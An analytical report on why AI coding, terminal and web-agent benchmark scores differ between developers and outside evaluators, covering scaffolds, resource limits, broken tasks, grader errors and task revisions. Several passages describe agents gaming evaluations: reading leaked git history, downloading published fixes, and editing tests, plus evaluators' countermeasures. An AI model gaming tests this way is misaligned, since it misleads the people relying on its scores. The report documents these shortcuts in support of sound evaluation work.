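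In October 2025 Scale AI removed the cost limit and allowed 250 turns, and GPT-5's score rose from 23.3% to 36.3%. The current leaderboard lists it at 41.8%, a further gain of 5.5 points. All three runs used SWE-agent. Scale had described the 36.3% as an initial result that might change, but the leaderboard gives no reason for the later increase. The two later scores are for high reasoning effort, and if the first run used less, part of the 13.0-point gain came from the added effort.

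If OpenAI had reported 40% for GPT-5, that score would have looked nearly 17 points too high compared with Scale's first score and slightly too low compared with its latest. The model and scaffold were the same throughout.

Later in October 2025, Scale AI added the mini-SWE-agent scaffold and reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's results with it were comparable to those with SWE-agent. The top five models on the leaderboard now use mini-SWE-agent and the rest use SWE-agent, so scores are standardised only within each group. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks 0.2 points above Claude Opus 4.5, but the two models were run on different scaffolds.

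In the table, the gap averages 1.4 points for the four models that Scale ran in mini-SWE-agent and 15.6 points for the three it ran in SWE-agent. SWE-agent may have caused the larger gaps, but Scale used mini-SWE-agent mainly for newer models, which may cope better with any unfamiliar scaffold. These two explanations are hard to separate. Scale's check on Sonnet 4.5 is evidence against the scaffold explanation, but it covers only one model, and Wizwand lists a 7.6-point difference between the same two scaffolds for that model on SWE-bench Verified.

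GPT-5.2's 29.9% seems to reflect a fault in Scale's run rather than the model's ability. The score is 11.9 points below Scale's score for the older GPT-5, although GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified in both OpenAI's tests and the outside runs with mini-SWE-agent. One possible cause is reasoning effort. Scale Labs labels GPT-5 "High" and GPT-5.4 "xHigh" but gives no level for GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 shares GPT-5.1's default of no reasoning, Scale may have run it without any. Another possible cause is the old 50-turn limit, since the leaderboard still includes some results from capped runs, shown in grey.

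The margin of error for GPT-5.2's score is also wrong. Scale gives ±2.15 points, but the usual formula gives ±3.3 for a score of 30% on 731 tasks. Scale lists the same ±2.15 for three models that scored between 9.7% and 11.4%, where it is about right, so someone may have copied it from one of them. The score itself may still be right, but the error is another reason not to treat the 25.7-point gap as evidence against OpenAI.

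### The Center for AI Safety's runs

CAIS tested models in Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line. To check its setup, CAIS also ran three OpenAI models in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. This is close to the test that Epoch AI could run for GPT-5.1.

| Model, at xhigh effort | OpenAI's figure | CAIS in Codex CLI | CAIS in Terminus-2 | Points recovered by switching to Codex CLI | Points left over |
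|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 12.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% | 14.7 | 0.3 |

The scaffold accounts for 58% of the gap for GPT-5.4, 77% for the mini model and 98% for nano. These are the best-controlled figures available for the scaffold's share of the gap between developer and outside scores. They fit Epoch AI's suggestion that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Noise could explain the remaining gap for any one model, although OpenAI's score is still higher for all three. CAIS also reports a 25% difference between the two scaffolds for the older GPT-5. This is presumably in percentage points, since the 4% it reports for GPT-5.4 matches the 4.2 points in the table.

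Anthropic's models could match or nearly match their reported scores without Anthropic's scaffold. In Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, compared with the 51.6% Anthropic reported, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, 3.3 points more than Anthropic reported. Scale's lower score for Opus 4.5 is therefore probably due to something about Scale's run, such as SWE-agent or its settings, and is only weak evidence that Anthropic overstated the result.

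Scale and CAIS disagree with each other more than either disagrees with the developers on some models. Scale gives GPT-5.4 59.1% and CAIS gives it 50.5%, with OpenAI's figure in between. The order of the leading models changes as a result:

| Source of both scores | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Leader and margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 57.7% | 53.4% | GPT-5.4 by 4.3 |
| Scale, mini-SWE-agent | 59.1% | 51.9% | GPT-5.4 by 7.2 |
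| CAIS, Terminus-2 | 50.5% | 56.7% | Opus 4.6 by 6.2 |

Both outside evaluators used a standardised scaffold that offers little besides a command line, yet the difference between the two models' scores still changed by 13.4 points from one evaluator to the other. A reader would learn more about which model was better at these tasks from seeing both results than from knowing that the scaffold was standardised.

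The evaluators' environments also differed. CAIS found the same kind of git-history leak that had inflated IQuest-Coder's score. Agents could also download the corrected code from GitHub, and CAIS published rollouts showing both shortcuts. To block them, it moved the original history to a hidden folder, gave the agent a new history with a single entry, and blocked five GitHub addresses. CAIS warns that stronger models may find ways around these fixes, and that copies of the benchmark in the official registry of Harbor, the evaluation framework it used, may still lack them. Two evaluators running SWE-bench Pro in Harbor could therefore give their agents different opportunities to cheat.

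If Scale's environment lacked these protections, the leak could have raised GPT-5.4's score there but not at CAIS. The leak cannot easily explain Opus 4.6's result, because that model scored higher at CAIS, where the leak had been closed. CAIS also stopped each attempt after 100 minutes, whereas Scale describes a limit on turns. A time limit could lower the score of a model that reasons slowly at its highest effort setting, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how many attempts ran out of time.

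### OpenAI's audit of the tasks

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, when it gave up SWE-bench Verified. In July, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

The audit began with an automated filter, which checked each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each flagged task in the project's code by running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the set. Five software engineers separately reviewed every flagged task, and by their verdicts 249 were broken, or 34.1% of the set.

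OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

- tests that demand a particular implementation the instructions never mention;
- instructions that omit something the tests require and that a programmer could not reasonably infer;
- tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix passes;
- instructions that point to the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found it in 4.1%. OpenAI may have undercounted such faults, because they let incorrect solutions pass and are easy to miss in a search that starts from failed attempts. However, the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged. Without some ordinary tasks mixed in, there is no way to tell how readily they would have called any task broken.

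Others had found similar faults before OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge benchmarks that rank its models. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. Its author had audited 100 random tasks, with Claude doing at least some of the analysis, and found that the most common problem was tests that checked too little. In a task from the project flipt, the tests required an operator meaning "is not one of" to behave like "is one of", because the original programmers had made that mistake and corrected it only later, so an agent that followed the requirements would fail. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

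Models can still pass some of the broken tasks. OpenAI notes that the best score on the public set reached 80.3%, which is 587 tasks. The agents judged only 531 tasks sound and the engineers 482, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count or 105 by the engineers'. Tests that check too little could account for about 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. That leaves at least 26 to 36 tasks with other faults, on which the model met requirements that the instructions did not state properly. It may have guessed the project's conventions, remembered the published solution or found that solution during the run.

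OpenAI says scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% is GPT-5's score in Scale Labs' first, capped runs. Measured from GPT-5's current score of 41.8%, the rise would be 38.5 points instead of 57.0, so about a third of the apparent progress comes from Scale's changes to how it ran GPT-5.

### Datacurve's check of the grader

Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE (unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview), measured how often SWE-bench Pro's tests misgrade solutions. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task. A language model then judged whether each solution worked. By its judgments, SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE's tests.

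If those rates held everywhere, an agent that truly solved a share *s* of the tasks would score 0.76*s* + 0.085(1 − *s*). An agent that solved 70% would score about 56%, and a perfect agent would score 76%. The reported 80.3% is higher than that, so the rates cannot apply equally to every task and model. The sample is also small. It has about 900 attempts but only 30 tasks, and one bad test affects all 30 attempts at its task. If each task's tests were either always or never at fault, the standard error on the 24% would be about 8 points. Datacurve stood to gain from a poor result for SWE-bench Pro, and the judge was itself a model that can err. Still, both this check and OpenAI's audit found that the tests often reject correct solutions.

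### What broken tasks do to a gap

When a developer and an outside evaluator use the same tests, broken tasks lower or raise both scores, so they explain little of the difference between them and may hide part of it. With Datacurve's error rates, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 6.75 points, because the tests reject some of the better run's correct solutions and accept some of the worse run's incorrect ones.

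Broken tasks create a gap when only one party removes or repairs them. For example, an agent that solves 75% of 511 sound tasks and 20% of 220 broken ones would solve 427 of the 731 tasks, or 58.4%. A laboratory that dropped the broken tasks could accurately report 75% for the same attempts, about 16.5 points more.

None of the developers in the table is known to have done this on SWE-bench Pro. Meta repaired the tests for five SWE-bench Verified tasks, but it says it ran SWE-bench Pro with the official scripts and environment images, and it mentions no repairs. Broken tasks are therefore unlikely to explain the gaps between these laboratories' scores and Scale's.

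Tasks that OpenAI calls broken could still contribute to the gap if their solutions leak. When a test accepts only one function name and the task doesn't state it, most honest attempts will fail, but an agent that finds the original fix in the git history can copy the name. Unprotected environments may therefore raise scores most on these tasks. CAIS could check this by running one model with and without its protections and comparing the change in score on the tasks OpenAI flagged with the change on the rest.

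## Terminal-Bench and ARC-AGI-3: machine resources, task revisions and context management

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can do technical work through a command line, such as compiling a program or fitting a statistical model. According to Epoch AI, each task is a folder containing an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script. The agent runs commands in the container until it decides it is finished, and the tests then check the container's final state. Merrill, Shaw and colleagues report in *Terminal-Bench* that version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with its own environment and a human-written solution.

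Agents on Terminal-Bench may install large packages from the internet or run programs that need a lot of memory, so their scores depend more on the computer than SWE-bench scores do. The maintainers have also revised or replaced the tasks several times, so two Terminal-Bench scores may come from different tests.

### Memory and processor limits

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores did not match those on the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how Anthropic found the cause and measured its effect.

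Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor power for each task. A container system needs two numbers, the amount it reserves for a container and the limit at which it shuts that container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief rise in memory use could end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The official leaderboard ran on a different hosting service, which let containers briefly exceed their allocation.

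Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one scaffold on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits.

| Limit on memory and processor | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

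Tripling the resource limits removed nearly two-thirds of the errors but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points. Fewer crashes can explain less than half of that increase, and the rest came from solutions that work only on a larger machine.

In the task `bn-fit-modify`, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data-science libraries, and under tight memory limits the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Others implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

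Repeating the benchmark would not average out this part of what Anthropic calls infrastructure noise, because an evaluator with tight resource limits would keep getting a lower score. The loss would be larger for models that favor resource-intensive tools.

The 6-point difference is between the two extremes. Two evaluators who both allow moderate headroom should differ by about 2 points at most for this reason. The effect was also smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, so memory probably explains little of the 6-to-9-point gaps between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its other models, though the size varied, and it has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

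Time limits and API speed can also affect scores. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the API slows down under heavy use, but it did not measure this. A developer can avoid the problem by reserving hardware for its evaluations, which outside evaluators can't easily do. Anthropic advises distrusting leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

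### What revised tasks do to scores

In May 2026 the maintainers released version 2.1, which fixes 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Their announcement, from Terminal-Bench (2026), describes three kinds of defect:

- Nine tasks relied on something outside the container that had changed since the maintainers built the benchmark. They had fixed the container images in place, but agents could also download material from the internet.
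- Eight tasks allowed too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently.
- Some tasks had instructions that did not match their tests. In `query-optimize`, the instructions asked for a PostgreSQL query, while the tests expected the output of Spark SQL, a different database system.

Most of the agents that the maintainers reran scored higher on version 2.1. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1 points. If its results on the 61 unchanged tasks stayed the same, its pass rate on the 28 revised tasks must have risen by about 38 points. An outsider's score on version 2.1 could therefore be 12 points higher than a developer's score on version 2.0, even if neither made an error.

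The revision changed the agents' ranking much less than their scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on both versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. That corresponds to a typical shift of one or two places. It is therefore reasonably safe to compare agents within either version, but not to compare scores across versions.

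A later revision did reverse the order of two leading models. On version 3.0, which introduced 74 harder tasks, Terminal-Bench reported 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 33.8% for Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. Version 4.0 removed eight of those tasks and revised about 20 others. *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a leaderboard page from Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, lists the same pairings at 37.3% and 44.5%, putting GPT-5.6 Sol 7.2 points behind.

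Removing tasks cannot explain all of Fable 5's gain. On version 3.0 it solved the equivalent of 25 of the 74 tasks. Even if it had failed all eight of the removed tasks, its score on the remaining 66 would have been only 37.9%. At least 6.6 points of the gain must come from the revised tasks, the new resource limits or variation between runs.

Version 4.0 also adopted Anthropic's method for setting resource limits. The maintainers ran the tasks with a lot of headroom and chose limits that do not affect the score. According to Terminal-Bench, every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely reach.

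The maintainers have also started using the version number to show what evaluators need to redo. A change in the first digit means that the tasks or the agents' environment have changed, so evaluators must run their agents again. A change in the second digit affects only the grader, so they can rescore saved attempts. After a change in the third digit, they can keep their old results. Version 4.1, for instance, keeps the 66 tasks of version 4.0 and corrects some of the tests. Rescoring the same attempts separates the grader's effect on the result from variation between runs.

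### Developers' and outsiders' scores

OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026). The official leaderboard lists the same model at 83.4% with OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold and 78.2% with Terminus 2. The change of scaffold accounts for 5.2 of the 9.8 points between OpenAI's figure and the Terminus 2 score. The remaining 4.6 points are about twice the leaderboard's margin of error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Machine resources, reasoning effort or a different version of Codex could all have contributed.

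A model can score higher in another scaffold than in its developer's own product. R&D World reports that Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 82.7% in mini-SWE-agent. The leaderboard lists it at 78.9% in Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenAI used that figure when comparing Opus 4.8 with its own models.

Tuning a scaffold until it does well on some tasks may also do little for others. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents a working agent to improve on each of five benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench. The coding agents could test their changes on one group of tasks, and the version that scored best there was then run on a separate group. Only 13 of the 25 final versions beat the agent they started from, about as many as coin tosses would produce. Small improvements would be hard to detect, because the separate groups average 49 tasks and a score near 50% would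 have a standard error of about 7 points if each task is pass or fail. The result is still a reason not to assume that a tuned scaffold's advantage will carry over to new tasks.

For GPT-6 Astra on version 4.0, the scores are much closer. OpenAI reported 57.9% in its release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, got 59.1% when it ran all 66 tasks three times each. It used mini-SWE-agent, according to its post archived by The Code. In a separate index for coding agents, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the model 56% in Codex.

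| Source | Scaffold | Attempts per task | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | not stated | probably 5 | 57.9% |
| Official leaderboard, from Snorkel AI | Codex | probably 5 | 58.2% ± 2.8 |
| Artificial Analysis | mini-SWE-agent | 3 | 59.1% |
| Artificial Analysis | Codex | 3 | 56% |

The first two scores imply five attempts at each of 66 tasks, or 330 in total, since 191 successes give 57.9% and 192 give 58.2%. No smaller number of attempts per task gives either figure. OpenAI's score and the leaderboard's therefore differ by one successful attempt, and they may come from the same run. OpenAI's table also matches the leaderboard exactly for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so OpenAI probably took at least some of its numbers from there. The two runs by Artificial Analysis are a better independent check.

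The four scores in the table span only about 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. If the leaderboard's ±2.8 is a 95% interval, as its size suggests, three attempts per task would give about ±3.6. Two such runs would have to differ by about 5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Artificial Analysis' two runs may also have differed in more than the scaffold. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an extra check on successful attempts, in which an AI agent reads the full rollout and looks for cheating, such as editing the tests or downloading a published solution. Any attempt it flags scores zero. If the company did not apply this check to its mini-SWE-agent run, a few disallowed successes could have lowered only the Codex score.

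The sources agree on GPT-6 Astra's score but differ on that of its closest rival, Claude Fable 5.1. The leaderboard lists Fable 5.1 at 57.9% in Claude Code, 0.3 points behind Astra, while OpenAI's table lists 55.8%. Artificial Analysis got 52.0% in mini-SWE-agent, which puts Fable 5.1 7.1 points behind Astra. The 5.9-point difference between the leaderboard and Artificial Analysis is close to the limit of what chance could produce. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold may put Fable 5.1 at a disadvantage even though it doesn't lower Astra's score.

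### One evaluator, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The gap for GPT-6 Astra was far larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, where the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The benchmark measures whether the agent finishes and how few actions it needs. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, ran both, so the gap cannot be due to a difference between a developer's machines and an outsider's.

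The two setups that ARC Prize calls harnesses differ in context management, the part of the scaffold that determines what information from earlier turns the model receives on each new call. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only what it chose to write in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness also returns the model's hidden reasoning from earlier calls, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation grows long, this harness uses OpenAI's compaction feature, which condenses earlier material so that the model can continue.

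Astra's notes were unusually precise. In one game it recorded the coordinates of each control and what the control did, in its own shorthand. But with the Standard harness it lost any reasoning it left out of its notes, as probably happened to MiniMax's M2 on tau-bench. In these games the loss may lead a model to repeat a failed move, and every wasted action lowers the score.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
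|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The 62.7% headline score comes from a run at max effort, and the 99.9% from a run at high effort. At the same setting, the difference ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. At max effort, the Provider Adapter run scored higher than the Standard run but cost less, $17,332 compared with $26,098.

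With the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), an odd result that would make sense if lost reasoning causes the gap. With no hidden reasoning, the model has none to lose between calls, whereas at low effort it may work something out and fail to write it down. This explanation is plausible, but ARC Prize did not test it. The Provider Adapter also combines returned reasoning with compaction, so how much each contributes to the gain cannot be determined from the scores. Running Astra with each feature alone would separate their effects.

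OpenAI claimed in its announcement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". OpenAI said in a footnote that it used its own harness, which changes two settings to better match real-world performance, and that the changes do not specifically target this benchmark. ARC Prize's result supports the 99.9% score.

The comparison in OpenAI's table is harder to defend because the footnote about changed settings applies only to Astra. The table lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, a score that probably comes from the Standard harness, since ARC Prize first announced that it would report both kinds of score when it published Astra's results. If so, Astra's 69.7-point lead reflects both a better model and better context management. With the Standard harness for both models, the lead would be 32.5 points, which is still large.

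ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score to use when comparing models because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. All the information needed to solve a game is available, and each model has to select which information to keep. ARC Prize also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

There is also a reasonable case for the higher figure. Like OpenAI's scores for GPT-5 in its own scaffold, it is closer to what customers can get from the model. It may also allow a fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize itself used a Provider Adapter run when it reported that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

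For ranking models, though, the higher figure is useful only when compared with scores from rivals that also used their developers' own context-management features. A comparison with Claude Opus 5 would require running it with Anthropic's. ARC Prize now labels both kinds of result on its leaderboard, so these comparisons will be possible once other companies' models have a Provider Adapter score.

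## Web agents: reported WebVoyager scores and later human evaluation

WebVoyager's 643 tasks run on 15 public websites, including Amazon and Booking.com. The sites' owners change them without notice, and evaluators can't save a copy to reuse, as they can with a coding agent's environment. Hongliang He and colleagues, who created the benchmark in 2024, reported a score of 59.1% for their own agent. By early 2025, several companies had reported scores above 80% for their own web agents. When people outside those companies later graded some of the same agents on revised or new tasks, the scores were lower, in one case by 59 points.

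### What the developers ran and who graded it

OpenAI's Operator is an agent that views browser screenshots and controls a virtual mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the model behind Operator, reported 87.0% on WebVoyager and called most of the tasks relatively simple. A separate note, *CUA eval extra information* (2025), describes the method. OpenAI removed 35 broken tasks, leaving 608, and gave the model each question without further instructions. The model had one attempt per task, with at most 200 steps, and GPT-4o graded the attempts using the benchmark's automatic procedure. OpenAI warned that its score might not be comparable with earlier ones, because other developers had tested at other times and removed different tasks.

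Zunic, in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, reports a slightly higher score of 89.1% for Browser Use, an open-source web agent, running on GPT-4o. The table adds four other agents, using details that Akkil and colleagues collected for their audit of the benchmark.

| Agent | Developer's score | Tasks run | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89.1% | 586 | A model, then people for some verdicts |
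| Operator | 87.0% | 608 | GPT-4o |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 85.85% | 635, some reworded | A model |
| Project Mariner (Google) | 83.5% | Not stated | Three people per task |
| Proxy (Convergence) | 82% | 640 | A model, then people for every task |
| Agent-E (Emergence AI) | 73.2% | 643 | One person per task |

The developers disagreed about how many of WebVoyager's 643 tasks were impossible. Convergence removed 3, OpenAI removed 35, and Browser Use says it removed 55, although its total of 586 implies 57. Operator solved about 529 of its 608 tasks, so by the bounds used earlier for SWE-bench Verified, its score on all 643 would have been between 82.3% and 87.7%. Browser Use solved about 522 of 586, which gives a range of 81.2% to 90.0%. Omitting tasks raised Operator's score by at most 4.7 points and Browser Use's by at most 7.9. Leaving tasks out was reasonable if they were impossible, but Akkil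 and colleagues say that many of Browser Use's 55 were only difficult.

Skyvern kept more tasks but made some easier. For example, it changed a task that asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating to ask for at least 4.5 stars, which saved the agent from searching through pages of results. Zunic mentions chocolate chip cookie recipes among the tasks that could not be solved, so Browser Use may have dropped the task that Skyvern reworded.

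Browser Use's grading is a more serious problem than its omissions. Zunic thought the benchmark's automatic judge was poor and added a third verdict, "unknown", for doubtful cases. People then reviewed the attempts marked "failed" or "unknown" and corrected the mistakes. They did not review the attempts marked as successes, so any failures among those went uncorrected.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 70. The judge accepts 60 of the successes and 12 of the 30 failures, so it gives a score of 72%, close to the true 70%. If people then recheck only the rejected attempts, they find the 10 missed successes and the score rises to 82%. Checking every attempt would have given 70%. Browser Use disclosed that it used this procedure, but its 89.1% is probably too high even for the tasks it ran.

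Developers have since reported higher scores. Steel.dev's WebVoyager leaderboard, last updated in March 2026, ranks Alumnium, an agent built on Claude Code, first at 98.5%. An agent could score at most 94.6% if the 35 tasks that OpenAI called broken were all still in the test and still impossible. Either Alumnium's evaluators dropped or repaired some of those tasks, some began to work again, or the grader accepted answers to impossible ones. The leaderboard also lists Notte, another agent, at 86.2% as reported by its developer and 79.0% as graded by a language model.

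### Emergence AI's audit

Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, which built Agent-E. Two annotators read all 643 tasks, and the team listed 11 shortcomings in the benchmark and its use. Five concern the tasks: they don't require the agent to stay on a particular website, some are ambiguous, more than 75 contain fixed dates, some have answers that depend on the time of day, and about 15% hardly need a browser. The other six concern evaluators, who run agents from different countries, treat blocked pages differently, use different graders, disagree about what counts as success, drop different tasks, and publish little besides the success rate.

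One hotel task had several of these faults. The original asked the agent to book a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, with a pool and free WiFi, for the weekend of March 3–5, 2024. An agent might reasonably try to make a reservation, which requires personal details and payment, though the task's author probably wanted it only to find a suitable hotel. The revised task asks the agent to find a hotel, names Booking.com as the site, and replaces the dates with placeholders that a script fills in before each test. It still includes "highly-rated", a term criticised elsewhere in the audit as open to interpretation, so graders depend on the accompanying guidelines to define it.

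The original task described a weekend stay from March 3 to 5, 2024, but those dates were wrong even before they expired, because they ran from Sunday to Tuesday. In 2023 they ran from Friday to Sunday. Browser Use updated old tasks by moving the year forward, which would make this stay run from Monday to Wednesday in 2025. The agent would then have to ignore either the word "weekend" or the dates.

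Other evaluators have moved dates by different amounts. For a task about a hotel in Bali from January 1 to 4, 2024, Browser Use's method changes the dates to January 2025, while Agent-E's developers added eight months to the dates in such tasks. Akkil and colleagues' script always sets the date 20 days ahead. The size of the shift matters because many travel sites make the agent click through a calendar month by month, and every extra month is another chance for a mistake.

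Location can change a task in a similar way. The sports site ESPN may leave ice hockey off its home page in some countries, and visitors in the European Union often have to dismiss a cookie notice before using a site. Emergence AI ran Agent-E from India. Akkil and colleagues compared 11 evaluations, only three of which reported a location.

Websites may also stop an agent with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software, or deny it access. The developers of Agent-E and Wilbur counted these cases as failures, while the other developers in the comparison did not say how they counted them. Under the revised rules, a person may solve a CAPTCHA, and the agent may try again after an outage or a block, but not after its own mistake.

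*Fara-7B* (2025), a report by Microsoft researchers on a small web agent, gives an idea of how much these rules can affect scores. While developing the system that produced the agent's training data, the researchers measured its success rate on WebVoyager after each change. Retrying after browser errors raised the rate from 49% to 53%. Running the browser through Browserbase, a hosting company whose sessions websites block less often, then raised it to 55%. An evaluator who did neither could therefore report a score about 6 points lower for the same system.

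### What could account for Operator's 68.6%

Akkil and colleagues then tested Operator on their 535 revised tasks, with 45 on search engines and 35 in each of the other 14 categories. People watched recordings of the attempts and judged them against written criteria, agreeing on 95.9% of verdicts. Operator succeeded on 367 tasks (68.6%), which is 18.4 points below OpenAI's figure. Its results ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. With only 35 tasks, the Booking.com result has a standard error of about 8 points, which is too small for chance to explain most of the difference between the two sites.

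The abstract contrasts the 68.6% with the 87% that OpenAI reported. The 68.6% comes from a test with revised tasks, however, and at least some of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. The easy tasks, such as finding the men's 100-metre world record, make up about 15% of the original set, or 96 tasks. If Operator solved all 96 in OpenAI's test, it solved about 433 of the other 512, or 84.6%. In that case, removing the easy tasks would lower its score by only 2.4 points.

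The harder replacement tasks could have lowered the score more. About 10% of the revised tasks require deeper reasoning, longer navigation or rapidly changing information. If these are the new tasks and Operator failed all of them, its score would fall from 84.6% to 76.1%. Removing easy tasks and adding hard ones would then account for at most 10.9 of the 18.4 points. At least 7.5 points must come from something else, such as the rule about which website to use. Operator could answer from any site in OpenAI's test, but the revised test counted a correct answer from the wrong site as a failure.

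The change of grader probably had a large effect too. Microsoft's researchers reported that their Fara-7B model scored 73.5% on an updated WebVoyager set with GPT-4o as the judge. Human annotators at Browserbase ran the model on the same tasks with the same software and scored it at 62%. GPT-4o's score was therefore 11.5 points too high. Since the model failed about 38% of the tasks, GPT-4o accepted about 30% of the failures, net of the successes it rejected. If it was equally lenient with Operator, human graders would have scored OpenAI's runs at about 81%, a smaller drop than Fara-7B's because Operator failed fewer tasks.

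Other measurements suggest an even larger effect. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that WebVoyager's judge accepted at least 45% of failed attempts (its false positive rate). If the judge accepted 45% of failures and rejected no successes, a reported 87% would correspond to a true score of about 76%. The judge could therefore account for roughly 6 to 11 points of the gap. These figures are rough because Rosset and colleagues tested the judge on other agents' attempts, and it may make different mistakes with Operator.

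Operator may have changed between the two tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator Agent gets o3 upgrade for more precise browser control*, OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, while API customers still got the older one. Akkil and colleagues don't give the model version or the date of their test. But an upgrade should have raised the score, so it is unlikely to explain the drop, and changes to the websites are a more likely explanation.

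Harder tasks and stricter grading could together explain nearly the whole gap without any error by OpenAI. Akkil and colleagues could have measured the effect of their revisions by running one agent on both sets of tasks with the same annotators. Agent-E was an obvious choice because human graders had already scored it at 73.2% on the original set, but Akkil and colleagues report no score for it on the revised one. They also list OpenAI's grader and number of removed tasks as unknown, although OpenAI had published both. They worked for a competitor, so they had some interest in a low score for Operator. However, they allowed people to solve CAPTCHAs for it and published their tasks and annotation tool, so others can repeat the test.

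### An outside run with OpenAI's kind of grader

Microsoft's researchers came closer to repeating OpenAI's test in *Fara-7B*. In October and November 2025, they ran computer-use-preview, the API version of OpenAI's model, on WebVoyager. They removed about 48 impossible tasks, updated the dates in another 50, and graded the attempts with GPT-4o and the benchmark's own prompts. The model averaged 70.9% over three runs, 16.1 points below OpenAI's 87.0%. Neither a stricter grader nor a new set of tasks can explain this gap.

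Several differences in setup could explain the gap between OpenAI's and Microsoft's scores. OpenAI allowed 200 steps and Microsoft allowed 100. The model used 38 steps on average, but the standard deviation was 34, so a fair number of attempts probably reached Microsoft's limit. OpenAI also ran the model in Operator's own browser because the model navigates by clicking on what it sees, including the address bar and the back button. OpenAI deliberately avoided Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers through code, but Microsoft's researchers used it. A Playwright screenshot normally shows only the web page, so the model may not have had the buttons it was trained to use.

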